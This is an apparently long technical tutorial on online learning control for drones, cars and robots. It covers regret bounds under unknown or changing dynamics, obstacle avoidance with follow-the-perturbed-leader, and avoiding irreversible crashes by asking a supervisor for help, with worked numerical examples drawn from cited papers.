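Simchowitz improves the rate to √T for strongly convex losses, because small model errors then matter less. In random wind of variance 1, with loss x² + u², the best gain for the small system is 0.54. A gain that is 0.05 too high adds 0.007 to the loss per step, and one that is 0.1 too high adds 0.027, about four times as much. If the extra loss grows with the square of the model error, an experiment of T₀ steps gives total regret of order T₀ + T/T₀, so about √T steps are enough to reach the √T rate.

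When the vehicle model is unknown, no algorithm can improve on √T regret, even if the disturbances are purely random. With a known model, the regret of Simchowitz's algorithm grows only as a power of log T, so nearly all of the regret comes from not knowing the vehicle. Simchowitz also cites a result that logarithmic regret is possible when the controller knows part of the system, which is a good reason to measure as much of the vehicle as possible on the ground.

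### Random commands close to the ground

In this example, the small system describes a drone's height error in metres, with a step of 0.2 seconds and a gain of 0.54. The drone hovers 30 cm above the ground in still air while the controller adds random commands of 0.2 m up or down. Four downward commands in a row are enough to make it hit the ground. On average, such a run occurs within 30 steps, or six seconds.

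Random commands of 0.05 m would never move the drone more than 8 cm. If wind is the main source of error, the controller needs 16 times as many of them to learn an equally accurate model as it would with commands four times the size. But each adds only a sixteenth as much to a quadratic loss, so the total loss from the experiment is the same. The smaller commands therefore don't reduce regret, but they are less likely to damage the drone.

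Climbing to a safe height before the experiment doesn't solve the problem, because the ground effect makes a model learned at 10 m wrong in the last half-metre, where errors matter most. Experiments near the ground violate both theorems' assumption that the whole disturbance sequence is fixed in advance, since the ground effect depends on height and height now depends on the coin flips. A reasonable compromise is probably to make small random movements at several heights on the way down, but neither theorem covers that.

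### Changes the controller knows about

When a 1.5 kg drone releases a 0.5 kg parcel, the same thrust produces a third more acceleration. The release changes the model's matrices at a known time and by a known amount. Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022) write in *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* that earlier work had shown that sublinear regret is possible for known linear dynamics, however much they vary.

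A single policy for the whole trip is a weak benchmark for a vehicle whose dynamics change along the way. Suppose steering has its full effect on the first half of a road and 0.3 times that effect on the second half, the loss is x², and the disturbances are random with variance 1. The best single gain is about 1.2, which gives an average loss of 1.26 per step. Using a gain of 0.9 on the first half and 3 on the second would lower the average loss to 1.00.

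Adaptive regret reflects this difference because it uses a separate benchmark for each stretch of the trip. If the largest regret on any stretch is sublinear and both halves are long, the controller's average loss must approach 1.00 on each half.

The choice of policy class also matters more when the dynamics vary. For a fixed vehicle, a disturbance-action policy can imitate linear feedback because the state is always the same weighted sum of past disturbances. If A changes, so do the weights, and a policy with fixed weights can no longer imitate the feedback. Minasyan and colleagues compare linear feedback, disturbance-action policies and policies that respond to the states the vehicle would have reached without commands. For each class, they construct a varying system in which one policy from that class has zero loss while every policy in the other two has a loss proportional to T. A regret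 bound against one class therefore no longer implies a similar bound against the others.

### Changes that nobody announces

An unexpected patch of ice is a harder case because the controller knows neither the new matrices nor when they change. Minasyan and colleagues prove that sublinear regret is then impossible in general. They use a system with A = 0 where B changes at random at every step, with standard deviation σ. Any algorithm has expected regret of at least a constant times σT against some disturbance-action policy.

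The rough reason is that the controller cannot distinguish wind from changes in how the vehicle responds to steering. Its disturbance estimate is off by the change in B times the command. This error is new at every step, so past data don't help remove it. The benchmark policy avoids the error because it responds to the true disturbance.

The result depends on the *system variability*, which is the average squared difference between the vehicle's response to commands at each step and its average response over the period. Minasyan and colleagues give an algorithm whose adaptive regret on an interval is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

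(length of the interval) × √(variability on the interval) + T^(2/3).

Regret therefore stays sublinear if the variability tends to zero as the trip gets longer. For example, a trip might include one patch of ice, 100 steps long, where steering has 0.3 times its normal effect. On a trip of 10,000 steps, the square root of the variability is about 0.07, so the first term is about 700, or 0.07 per step. On a trip of a million steps with the same patch, the first term is about 7,000, or 0.007 per step. If instead one per cent of every road is icy, the first term stays at about 0.07 per step however long the trip is.

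The bound is also favourable when grip stays constant over long stretches. Variability within each stretch is then zero, which leaves only the T^(2/3) term, or about 464 for a trip of 10,000 steps. This term doesn't shrink with the interval, so the bound is of little use on stretches much shorter than 464 steps, such as a typical patch of ice, which a car crosses in perhaps 20 steps.

The algorithm would also be slow to detect the ice. It divides the trip into short blocks and, with probability T^(−1/3), uses a block as an experiment, sending random commands to update its estimate of the vehicle. If errors shrink to 36% of their size at each step, as in the small system with a gain of 0.54, a block lasts nine steps and about one block in 22 is an experiment. That is roughly one experiment every 20 seconds, so a car usually crosses a two-second patch of ice without one. If an experiment did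 fall on the ice, the car would steer randomly for nine steps.

A better algorithm could not fully fix this. Minasyan and colleagues show that for the underlying estimation problem, in which every experiment adds to the loss, no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than the interval's length on every interval. Their regret bound also assumes that the matrices for every step are fixed in advance, but a car that slows down reaches the ice later, so its own commands affect when the matrices change.

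Linear feedback is even harder to compete with. Finding a gain within a small constant factor of the best is NP-hard for some varying systems, even when the dynamics and losses are known and there are no disturbances. Minasyan and colleagues give an algorithm with sublinear regret against gains that stabilise the varying system, but it is too slow to run. Its regret is of order T^(1 − 1/(2(d+3))), where d is the number of entries in the gain matrix. For a drone whose gain matrix has 48 entries, halving the average regret would take a flight about 5 × 10³⁰ times as long.

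The contrast with known dynamics suggests that money is probably better spent on a friction sensor, a weather map or warnings from the car ahead than on a better learning algorithm. Each of these turns an unannounced change into a roughly known one.

### Local guarantees for nonlinear vehicles

Small random commands show how a vehicle responds near its current state. For a linear vehicle, that is how it responds everywhere. A hovering drone, however, learns little about drag in fast forward flight. Lin, Preiss and colleagues (2024), in *Online Policy Optimization in Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, therefore drop the aim of identifying the whole model and ask only for good predictions along the path the vehicle takes. Their simplest example is

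x(t+1) = x(t) + Δ(u(t) + φ(x(t))·a + w(t)),

where Δ is the time step, φ is a known list of functions and a is a list of unknown coefficients. The controller issues u(t) = −k x(t) − φ(x(t))·â, which cancels the force it predicts and adds feedback. One routine updates the estimate â from prediction errors, and another updates the gain k by gradient descent on the loss.

To update the gain, the controller needs both the size of the predicted force and the rate at which that force changes with the state. A drone's model might predict the lift correctly at 20 cm but be wrong about how fast it grows as the drone descends, and the controller would then adjust the gain in the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues show that a little randomness in the state helps, because if the drone keeps bobbing slightly, the predictions can't stay accurate unless that rate is roughly right too.

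Because the loss can have several minima in the gain, the bound is on the *local regret*, the sum of the squared slopes of the loss at the policies the controller used. Sublinear local regret means the controller spends most of the trip near policies where small changes have little effect on the loss. These policies need not be good, since a controller stuck at the peak of the loss, as in the earlier example of gradient descent on a gain, would have no local regret.

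The bound also contains terms proportional to T that grow with the size of the random disturbances. It is sublinear only if the disturbances get smaller on longer trips and the known parts of the system vary little in total, so the sublinear guarantee doesn't cover persistent turbulence. The full result requires commands that can directly cancel any unknown force. A drone with tilting rotors can do that, but an ordinary quadrotor has to lean over before it can push sideways.

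In simulation, Lin and colleagues changed the unknown coefficients every 40,000 steps. The estimates didn't necessarily converge to the true values, but the tracking error became small. The total loss was well below that of a fixed-gain adaptive controller.

In *On-the-fly control of unknown nonlinear systems with sublinear regret*, Vinod, Israel and Topcu (2022) consider how to control a newly damaged aircraft using only data from its current flight. Their controller minimises the loss one step ahead. It needs the value and slope of that loss for each command it has tried, and a known bound L on how fast the slope can change. Each past data point then gives an upper and a lower bound on the loss of an untried command. Both bounds differ from the true loss by at most L times the squared distance to the nearest data point. The regret grows sublinearly, and no algorithm of this kind can guarantee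 slower growth in the worst case.

This regret compares the chosen command with the best one at the state the aircraft has reached. This comparison can favour the wrong policy because it ignores earlier mistakes, as the three-step example in the first section showed. For example, an aircraft could choose the best command at every moment of an approach it should never have begun. Vinod and colleagues acknowledge this lack of foresight and accept it because they have no model to look further ahead with.

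### A bound that grows with the trip but shrinks with the preview

Some nonlinear systems become exactly linear when one adds the right extra variables, which is called a Koopman embedding. Suppose z₁ becomes 0.99z₁ at each step and z₂ becomes z₂ + z₁² + u, which is nonlinear because of the square. Treating z₁² as a third variable makes all three equations linear, since z₁² becomes 0.9801z₁² at each step.

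Pai, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding*, use such embeddings for a vehicle that follows a moving target and knows the target's next W positions. The controller doesn't need the equations or the extra variables. It plans with combinations of trajectory segments recorded beforehand, applies the first command of the plan and then plans again. Its regret against a clairvoyant controller is at most of order

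W² λ^(2W) T,

where λ is below 1 and depends on how quickly errors fade.

For a fixed W, this bound grows linearly in T, but the factor in front of T can be tiny. If errors shrink to 36% of their previous size at each step, λ is about 0.68 and the factor is 0.53 for a preview of five steps, 0.045 for ten and 0.00008 for twenty. With a two-second preview at ten steps a second, the bound for 10,000 steps is 0.8 times a constant, while a √T bound would be 100 times a constant. The linear bound could well be more useful on any real flight, but the constants differ, so this comparison alone isn't enough to rank two methods.

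A survey drone's flight plan is usually available two seconds ahead, so the preview is a reasonable assumption. The other assumptions are harder to meet. The embedding has to be exact, the recorded data have to be varied enough, and the model has no disturbances, which excludes wind. Pai and colleagues recorded 2W + 24 steps of random commands in their simulations. This is another form of the experiment described above, but an engineer can do it in a safe place before the trip.

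### Predicting well and controlling well

Zhou and Tzoumas (2024), in *Simultaneous System Identification and Model Predictive Control with No Dynamic Regret*, learn the unknown part of the dynamics in flight. They assume

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + g(x(t))u(t) + h(z(t)),

where f and g are known, h is not, and z(t) contains whichever states and commands h depends on. Such a system is *control-affine*: apart from h, the command enters linearly, although its effect may depend on the state. The function h could stand for drag, ground effect or the wrong mass.

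Before the flight, the controller draws M random wave-shaped functions, called random Fourier features. Its estimate of h is a weighted sum of them. At every step, it uses the current estimate to plan a short way ahead and applies the first command of the plan, a method called model predictive control. It then measures the next state, calculates what h must have been, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent on the squared prediction error.

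The benchmark is a clairvoyant controller, which is given h in advance. The forces on it depend on its own states and commands, rather than being copied from the learning controller's run. This avoids the replay problem in the example of the drone in the lee of a building.

Zhou and Tzoumas give a bound that grows like √T for the regret of the predictions, measured by squared error, and one that grows like T^(3/4) for the regret of the control loss. An example shows how the first rate can lead to the second. Over T = 10,000 steps, squared errors that total 100 average 0.01, so a typical error is 0.1. If each error raises the loss by a proportional amount, the extra loss is about 0.1 per step, or 1,000 in total, which is T^(3/4). They do not prove that this rate is the best possible.

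Good predictions don't always lead to good control. For example, a drone that can pass a building on either side might have a model that wrongly predicts strong wind on the left. The drone then always goes right, where its predictions are perfect. Its prediction regret is zero, but it never measures the calm air on the left, so the model isn't corrected. Zhou and Tzoumas exclude such cases by assuming that the controller's plan has a low loss whenever the vehicle is close to the target, for every estimate of h the controller might use.

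That assumption fails in a steady wind if the loss is x² + u², because a drone needs a constant nonzero command to hold its position, so its loss can never be zero. Zhou and Tzoumas note that the assumption is hard to verify when the loss includes control effort, but they still use such losses in their tests.

The "no dynamic regret" in the title means that the average excess loss tends to zero, not that there is none. It also requires h to explain everything the known model leaves out. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a version of the bound for unmodelled noise e(t):

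T^(3/4) + √(T × the sum of ‖e(t)‖²).

If the noise has a constant root-mean-square size e, the second term is eT, which grows linearly with T. Linear growth is unavoidable because, as an earlier section showed for random wind, no controller without foresight can come within 1.02 per step of the clairvoyant one in the small system.

When the error does depend on the state, learning it as a function clearly works better than treating it as an arbitrary disturbance. Zhou and Tzoumas simulated a cart that balances a pole, with the masses and pole length in the model set to 75% of their true values. Their controller stabilised the pole fastest, and its prediction error fell to around 0.1 within two seconds. A predictive controller with an added correction from nonstochastic control did about as well as one that learned nothing. Results improved with up to about 500 features, but with 250 or more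 their Python program was too slow for real-time control.

### What changes with a neural network

A neural network can replace the random features if engineers train it beforehand and the controller adjusts only the last layer's weights in flight. The prediction is then still linear in the weights that change. Zhou and Tzoumas include this case, provided the network's outputs are bounded and some choice of last-layer weights reproduces h almost exactly. The second condition may fail in a storm if the training flights were all in light wind. The error left by even the best weights then acts like the noise e(t) and adds regret in proportion to T.

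If the controller adjusts all the layers, the squared prediction error is no longer convex. For example, in the one-neuron network α tanh(θz), the weights α = θ = 1 and α = θ = −1 give identical predictions, but halfway between them, at α = θ = 0, the prediction is always zero. The gradient of the error is also zero there, so gradient descent that starts at that point never leaves it. The √T bound on prediction regret relies on convexity, so it no longer applies.

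Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, avoids the need for convexity by assuming that the controller finds almost the best fit to all past data at every step, which takes a great deal of computation for a large network. The controller then picks the command for which the model predicts exactly the desired output. The tracking error is therefore the noise minus the prediction error, and the average squared tracking error approaches the noise variance, the lowest possible value. Prediction and control regret coincide here only because the loss leaves out control effort and the model can be inverted.

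With d adjustable parameters and normally distributed noise, Li's bound on the summed squared prediction error grows as T^(d/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Li proves that this rate can't be improved in general for this type of controller. The table lists the corresponding average error per step and, in the last column, the factor δ^(4/(d+2)) that limits the remaining error when the model misses effects of relative size δ = 0.01.

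| Parameters | Average squared prediction error | Increase in flight length needed to halve it | Factor for 1% unmodelled effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−2/3) | 2.8 times | 0.002 |
| 10 | T^(−1/6) | 64 times | 0.22 |
| 100 | T^(−1/51) | 2 × 10¹⁵ times | 0.83 |

Even a small network has more than 100 parameters. Real networks may well learn much faster than the bound suggests, since it has to cover the worst model of a given size. But anyone who needs a guarantee has a strong reason to train the network beforehand and adjust only the last layer, where the exponent doesn't depend on the number of weights.

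Li assumes noise with mean zero given the past, so a steady wind has to be part of the model. Li also assumes that the parameters lie within known limits, and gives an example of what can happen otherwise. The model contains a strong force that acts only within 0.25 of an unknown position θ. The true position is 0 and the vehicle starts at 1, where the force is absent. At each step, the estimator places the force at the vehicle's current position. This fits the earlier data perfectly, because the vehicle has never been there before. The controller then pushes against a force that doesn't exist, and the vehicle's distance from the target doubles at every step.

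If θ must lie between −10 and 10, the doubling stops once the vehicle is well beyond 10, because the estimator can no longer place the force at the vehicle's position. The vehicle returns to the target on the next step, and its long-run average loss is zero, even though it was 16 units off course before returning.

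## Obstacles, crashes and other irreversible events

Even with a perfect model of the vehicle, a pillar in its path causes two problems for the theory. The loss near the pillar is not convex. Hitting the pillar may also end the trip, but the bounds in the earlier sections assume that the trip continues.

### Why an obstacle makes the loss non-convex

Suppose a drone flies towards a pillar on its planned path. Let x be its sideways position as it passes, with the pillar at 0. Passing at x = −1 or x = 1 is safe, but x = 0 is a collision. A convex loss at the midpoint can't exceed the average of the losses at the two ends, so no convex loss can make the collision worse than both safe passes. A nonconvex loss such as −x² can, because it is highest at the pillar and falls on both sides. Averaging decisions often helps with convex losses, but it is dangerous here because averaging the safe positions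 −1 and 1 gives a collision.

Snyder, Booker and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning for Obstacle Avoidance*, gave a regret bound for a reward of this kind. An ordinary planner supplies a path, x(t) is the deviation from it, and a learning controller adds corrections. The controller uses a disturbance-action policy with an added constant offset. After each step, it can calculate the reward that any set of weights M would have earned:

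r(M) = min over j of ‖x^M − p_j‖² − ‖x^M‖²_Q − ‖u^M‖²_R.

Here p_j is the position of the j-th obstacle in sensor range, and x^M and u^M are the state and command that M would have produced in the logged wind. The last two terms quadratically penalize straying from the path and control effort, with weights Q and R. Only the nearest obstacle counts at each step.

When the reward adds up squared distances from obstacles, the best policy in hindsight may be one that crashes. Suppose the drone passes ten pillars. Ignoring the penalties, a policy that clears each pillar by 1 m earns 10 points, while one that clears nine by 1.2 m and hits the tenth earns 12.96.

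### How the √T rate survives

With one obstacle, the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, because the state is linear in them. Maximising a quadratic function zᵀPz + pᵀz over all z of length at most D is called a *trust-region problem*. It isn't convex in general, but a computer can solve it efficiently. If the best z lies on the boundary, it satisfies (λI − P)z = p/2 for some λ at least as large as every eigenvalue of P. Except in special cases, the solver only has to adjust λ until z has length D.

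For example, in the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t), a constant command b moves the drone to 10b in still air. The pillar stands at 0.1, and b must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The squared distance is (10b − 0.1)², so P = 100 and p = −2. The condition gives b = −1/(λ − 100), which reaches the limit of −0.1 at λ = 110. The drone then passes at −1, on the opposite side of zero from the pillar.

Always choosing the weights with the highest total reward so far doesn't guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose the drone can pass each pillar at −1 or 1, and the first pillar stands at 0.05, so that −1 earns 0.2 more. The next pillars stand at −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and so on. The side with the higher total then always earns less at the next pillar. The drone earns 0.81 per pillar, while always passing on the same side would average about 1.01, so regret grows in proportion to the number of pillars.

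*Follow-the-perturbed-leader* avoids this by adding a random bonus to the totals. If one side starts with a random advantage of order √T, a lead that swings by 0.4 rarely changes the choice, and the drone mostly stays on one side. The bonus can reduce the total reward by about √T, and the remaining switches reduce it by about as much again. Snyder and colleagues apply this method to the disturbance weights, and their bound is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the problem.

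A tiny shift of a pillar can change the best side from left to right. With the pillar at 0.05, choosing the wrong side loses only 0.2, and the loss shrinks to zero as the pillar approaches the centre, where the two sides are equally good.

The argument seems to have a gap when several obstacles are in range. Snyder and colleagues give each obstacle a weight, with the weights summing to 1. They then alternate between solving the trust-region problem for the weighted average of the squared distances and shifting weight towards the obstacle that this solution passes most closely. They treat the result as the equilibrium of a game.

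Suppose pillars stand at −1 and 1, and the drone can move at most 0.5 from the centre. The centre is the best place, at a squared distance of 1 from both pillars. But with equal shares, the weighted average is 1 + x², which is highest at −0.5 and 0.5, where one pillar is only 0.5 away. Changing the shares can move the drone from one end to the other, but never to the centre. A penalty of more than x² for leaving the path would fix this case, but then a drone facing a single pillar on its planned line would score highest by flying into it. The √T rate therefore needs a solver that finds the best weights, which may be slow with many obstacles.

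### Simulated races

Snyder and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing vehicle whose planned path ran straight through 50 obstacles. The vehicle could detect only the obstacles within sensor range. The disturbances were random, sinusoidal, or adversarial.

The table compares the learning controller with two others, giving the fraction of passes that failed and, in brackets, the average quadratic cost of the successful ones. RRT*, an optimistic planner, searches for a short path by growing a random tree and ignores disturbances. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a worst-case method, calculates the states from which the most harmful disturbance could force a collision and keeps the vehicle out of them.

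| Controller | Random | Sine wave | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planner | 0.60 (0.27) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learning controller | 0.06 (0.51) | 0.04 (0.49) | 0.26 (1.57) |
| Worst-case reachability | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.00 (0.59) | 0.00 (1.01) |

The learning controller learned the pattern in the sine-wave disturbance and passed obstacles on the right, while the worst-case method used both sides equally. This lowered the cost from 0.59 to 0.49, although the spread in each figure was about 0.14. Under adversarial disturbances, the learning controller had more failures and a higher cost than the worst-case method. The optimistic planner was a weak baseline because it left no safety margin around the obstacles.

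These simulations don't test the theorem directly, because the code used gradient descent to learn the weights and the bound covers only follow-the-perturbed-leader.

The course also suited the benchmark, because all the pillars stood on the planned line and a fixed policy could clear them with one constant offset. The policy doesn't take obstacle positions as an input, so a fixed policy can respond to wind but can't go left around one pillar and right around the next unless the wind happens to differ between them.

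The method performed badly on a slalom course where some gates were 20 m from the planned path. The walls beside a gate look the same in both directions until the gap comes into sensor range, and a wrong turn at one gate can make the next unreachable. Snyder and colleagues compare this to a skier overshooting a gate, and regard it as a hard case that breaks the method's assumption of small, local corrections. No constant offset passes gates on alternating sides, so a controller could have zero regret and still hit them.

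### A quadruped robot among pillars

The hardware test used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to walk 10 m through a dense field of cylinders. It detected them with lidar and did all its computing on board. The optimistic planner was now A*, a grid search, with a margin of 0.25 m around each obstacle. It replanned every second, and the robot acted four times a second. Snyder and colleagues ran the planner with and without the learning controller three times each on seven layouts, and counted any contact as a collision.

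| Controller | Path length | Largest deviation | Collisions in 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* planner | 10.61 m | 0.62 m | 12 |
| Learning controller | 10.59 m | 0.63 m | 7 |
| Worst-case reachability | 11.13 m | 1.16 m | 0, simulated only |

A one-sided test of the difference between 12 and 7 gave p = 0.074. The evidence is probably a little weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test treats the 21 runs as independent although each layout was used three times.

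The learning controller still collided in a third of its runs. This is consistent with the bound, which limits the difference in total reward between the controller and the best fixed policy but doesn't limit collisions. The runs also lasted only about 40 control steps, and a robot that turns doesn't follow the linear model exactly.

Snyder and colleagues accept the collisions because they consider the worst-case routes overly conservative. They add that the reachability method had a complete map of the obstacles and a model of the disturbances, neither of which the walking robot had. The reachability method also took several seconds per calculation, which was too slow to use during the walk.

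The practical objections are stronger than the efficiency objection. The worst-case route was only 5% longer, and if the robot were a drone near people, that would be worth accepting to avoid a one-in-three chance of contact. But the route's zero contacts come from a simulation with the correct map, and nobody knows how often the real robot would have touched a cylinder on it.

### Later work on non-convex losses

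The steady-state method of Hebbar and colleagues is the closest theoretical successor and also uses follow-the-perturbed-leader. They note that their √T bound extends to non-convex losses with bounded steepness. The controller chooses a target state, holds it for a batch of steps while the vehicle settles, then chooses again. With κ = 2 and γ = 0.1, a batch lasts 14 steps. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 14 m/s covers 20 m before it can respond to an obstacle that has just appeared.

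The constants are also large. For one state variable with these values of κ and γ, the bound exceeds the largest regret the losses allow until about 320,000 steps, or nine hours, have passed. The controller must also solve each non-convex problem to an accuracy of order 1/T. For obstacles, the benchmark is again a single resting position, which has the same weakness as a constant offset on a slalom course.

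*Hierarchical Decision Making with Structured Policies* (2026) uses a loss that avoids the problem with the ten pillars. Each obstacle at position o adds

A exp(−‖p − o‖² / 2σ²)

to the loss, where p is the robot's position, A is the height of the penalty and σ its width. With A = 10 and σ = 0.5 m, the loss is 10 at the centre of the pillar, 1.35 at a distance of 1 m and almost nothing at 2 m. Clearing all ten pillars by 1 m now has a loss of 13.5, while clearing nine by 1.2 m and hitting the tenth has a loss of 15.1. A larger A would widen the gap. In a simulated navigation task, the robot planned with a learned convex substitute for this loss and reached its goal in 4.45 seconds on average, compared with 8.10 for a similar method without the learned term.

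Moving obstacles are harder because they may react. In a simulation presented only as a proof of concept, Snyder and colleagues tested a vehicle among a crowd of pedestrians who didn't avoid it. The vehicle collided mainly where several fast pedestrians were close together. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) reports on a vehicle that follows a target. When the target reacted to its pursuer, average regret fell even though average prediction error rose, because the benchmark controller's cost had risen. In traffic, falling regret could likewise mean that the benchmark is doing worse.

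### When a crash ends the run

A regret bound requires a limit on the loss at each step, since a single mistake with unlimited loss would make the total loss unlimited. It also requires the run to continue, so that good performance later can make up for early mistakes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. A drone might face such a choice at a fork in a canyon where cables block one branch. If the drone loses 1 at every step after flying into the cables, a wrong turn at the first step gives a regret of T − 1 over T steps. A controller that can only guess has an expected regret of about half that, whatever it learns afterwards.

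The total loss also depends on what is counted after a crash. With a gain of 0.54, the bridge-inspection drone described earlier had a loss of 0.37 per step, or 370 over 1,000 steps. If counting stops at a crash after 100 steps, the total is 37, and the crash looks like an improvement. The crash would need a penalty of at least 333 to cancel this advantage.

Regret that compares commands only at the state the vehicle has reached, as in the earlier example of the damaged aircraft, does not include the lasting damage. Under this definition, a drone caught in the cables incurs no further regret, because every command is equally useless.

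### Penalties, constraints and restarts

The simplest fix is to give a crash a large but finite penalty. Suppose a drone passes a pillar with a clearance of d, and the detour has a loss of (d / 0.2 m)². Gusts move the drone sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.11 m, the typical drift in the bridge example. The drone crashes if they move it more than d towards the pillar. The engineer chooses among clearances of 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 and 0.55 m.

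| Crash penalty | Best clearance | Chance of a crash per pillar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 m | 1 in 740 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 m | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 m | 1 in 3.5 million |

Each hundredfold increase in the penalty adds only 11 cm of clearance, so a heavy penalty need not make the drone useless. But the probabilities in the last column are correct only if very rare gusts follow the normal distribution, and near a building they may not. A larger penalty also raises the regret bound, so it doesn't by itself reduce the number of crashes the bound allows (see the section on safety cases).

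A learner also needs examples of crashes, or a model that predicts them, before the penalty has any effect. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) assigns a penalty of 25 to failing to predict a collision. The main simulation produced no collisions, so this penalty had no effect, and a second simulation changed how strongly obstacles repelled the robot in order to produce some. In the second simulation, a baseline predictor detected 85% of the collision cases. A fixed penalty weighting raised this to 96.6%, and an adaptive weighting raised it to 98.4%.

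Missed cases fell from 40 to 9 and then to about 4, but false alarms rose. The fixed weighting flagged 41% of the harmless cases as risky, and the adaptive one flagged 80%. The study recommends the fixed weighting for most uses, which seems right, since a drone that stops in four out of five harmless situations would be unlikely to finish an inspection.

A hard constraint removes the trade-off by forbidding any command that could lead to a collision. The next section covers methods that enforce such constraints while the controller learns.

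Restarts limit the loss from a crash. If 10,000 steps consist of 100 episodes of 100 steps, a wrong turn can spoil at most 100 steps, and the controller can use what it learned in the next episode. This describes a simulator well, and perhaps small drones in a netted hall with spare propellers, but not a car on a public road, because a restart can't undo the harm of hitting a cyclist.

People can also provide the restart. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) considered a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't retrieve it. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, so the robot asks for human intervention only when necessary. Because a person can put the object back, the robot can learn from the mistake.

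### Asking a supervisor

When a mistake can't be undone, the controller has to ask for help before it acts. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a controller that can consult a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of completing the whole trip safely. The controller tries to make that chance nearly as high as the mentor's.

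Sublinear regret is too weak to prevent catastrophes. If a controller adds a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps, the added risks sum to √T, which is sublinear. Yet over 10,000 steps, this is a 1% risk per step, and a catastrophe is almost certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore require *subconstant* regret, meaning that the total extra risk over the whole trip tends to zero as trips get longer. This is possible even though risk accumulates during a trip, because the controller knows T in advance and is more careful at every step of a longer trip.

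Their algorithm, in the more general version of the 2025 paper, does the following at each step:

1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the supervisor would do in the current state.
2. The controller looks for a similar state in which it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar, and in which the supervisor chose that same action.
3. If the nearest such state is further away than a threshold ε, the controller asks the supervisor and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.
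4. It also asks at random now and then, to keep training the learning algorithm.

The key assumption, *local generalisation*, is that if an action was right in one state, taking it in a state at distance δ from it adds at most Lδ to the risk, where L is a constant. A wrong prediction in a familiar state therefore adds at most Lε.

With one state variable, ε is 1/√T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a trip of 10,000 steps allows about 10 wrong predictions, each adding at most 0.01L to the risk, for a total of at most 0.1L. A trip of a million steps allows about 32, each adding at most 0.001L, for a total of about 0.03L. The bound on the total falls as trips get longer because the risk per wrong prediction shrinks faster than the number of wrong predictions grows.

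Local generalisation suits some obstacles better than others. Suppose a drone is 1 cm left of a pillar's centre line and the supervisor would pass on the left. Copying an answer from 1 cm right of the line sends the drone round the right side, which is almost as safe. Copying is more dangerous near a power line, because climbing is the right command just above it but causes a collision just below it. If two states 2 cm apart need opposite commands to avoid a collision, L must be about 50 per metre, and the bound on the risk grows in proportion to L.

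### When asking is enough

Help from a supervisor isn't enough on its own to prevent catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the supervisor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case a controller that asks for help at a vanishing rate will almost certainly cause a catastrophe on a long enough trip, even if the supervisor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and learning which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. For a controller that asks Q questions in T steps, the proof uses about √(QT) sections, so the controller must guess in most of them. If L is 1 and the controller asks 100 questions in 10,000 steps, there are 1,000 sections, and its chance of finishing safely is roughly 30%. With 1,000 questions in a million steps,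 the chance falls to about 2%.

The positive results therefore assume that the supervisor follows a fixed rule from a known and reasonably simple class. "Brake whenever the road is colder than some threshold" is simple enough, as long as the temperatures on the trip aren't repeatedly chosen to fall right next to it.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to performing well in general. Plaut and colleagues compare the controller's total reward with what the supervisor would have earned from the same starting state, each along its own trajectory, as in policy regret. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. With n state variables, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like

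T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and a logarithm in the regret. They believe this is the first sublinear bound for an endless variety of states in which mistakes may be irreversible and nobody resets the system.

The proof relies on the controller never observing rewards or risks. Its behaviour can't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophic, so the bound on extra risk must hold for every definition of catastrophe at once. The states the controller visits must therefore be close to those the supervisor would have visited. The regret is then at most about T times the small total risk from the previous calculation, which gives T^(3/4) for one state variable.

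Whether the result is useful for a real vehicle depends on the number of state variables. The table shows the share of steps at which the controller would ask for help, ignoring constants.

| State variables | Trip of 10,000 steps | Trip of 1,000,000 steps | Increase in trip length that halves the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 64 times |
| 12 | 70% | 59% | 67 million times |

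A drone with twelve state variables would still ask for help at more than half of its steps after 28 hours of flying. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that data recorded before deployment could greatly reduce the need for questions. An engineer could also limit the controller's questions to one or two important quantities, such as speed and road temperature, but this works only if situations that are similar in those quantities are really alike.

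The regret compares the controller with the supervisor rather than the best possible driver, so the supervisor doesn't have to be perfect, but a careless one makes the guarantee weak. According to the 2024 paper, a high-stakes system should have a supervisor who is almost always safe, and if none exists, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether".

The theorem also assumes that the controller observes the full state and measures the distance between states perfectly, which in practice means it always recognises an unfamiliar situation. Black ice that looks like wet asphalt breaks this assumption, because the controller mistakes it for a familiar surface and doesn't ask for help.

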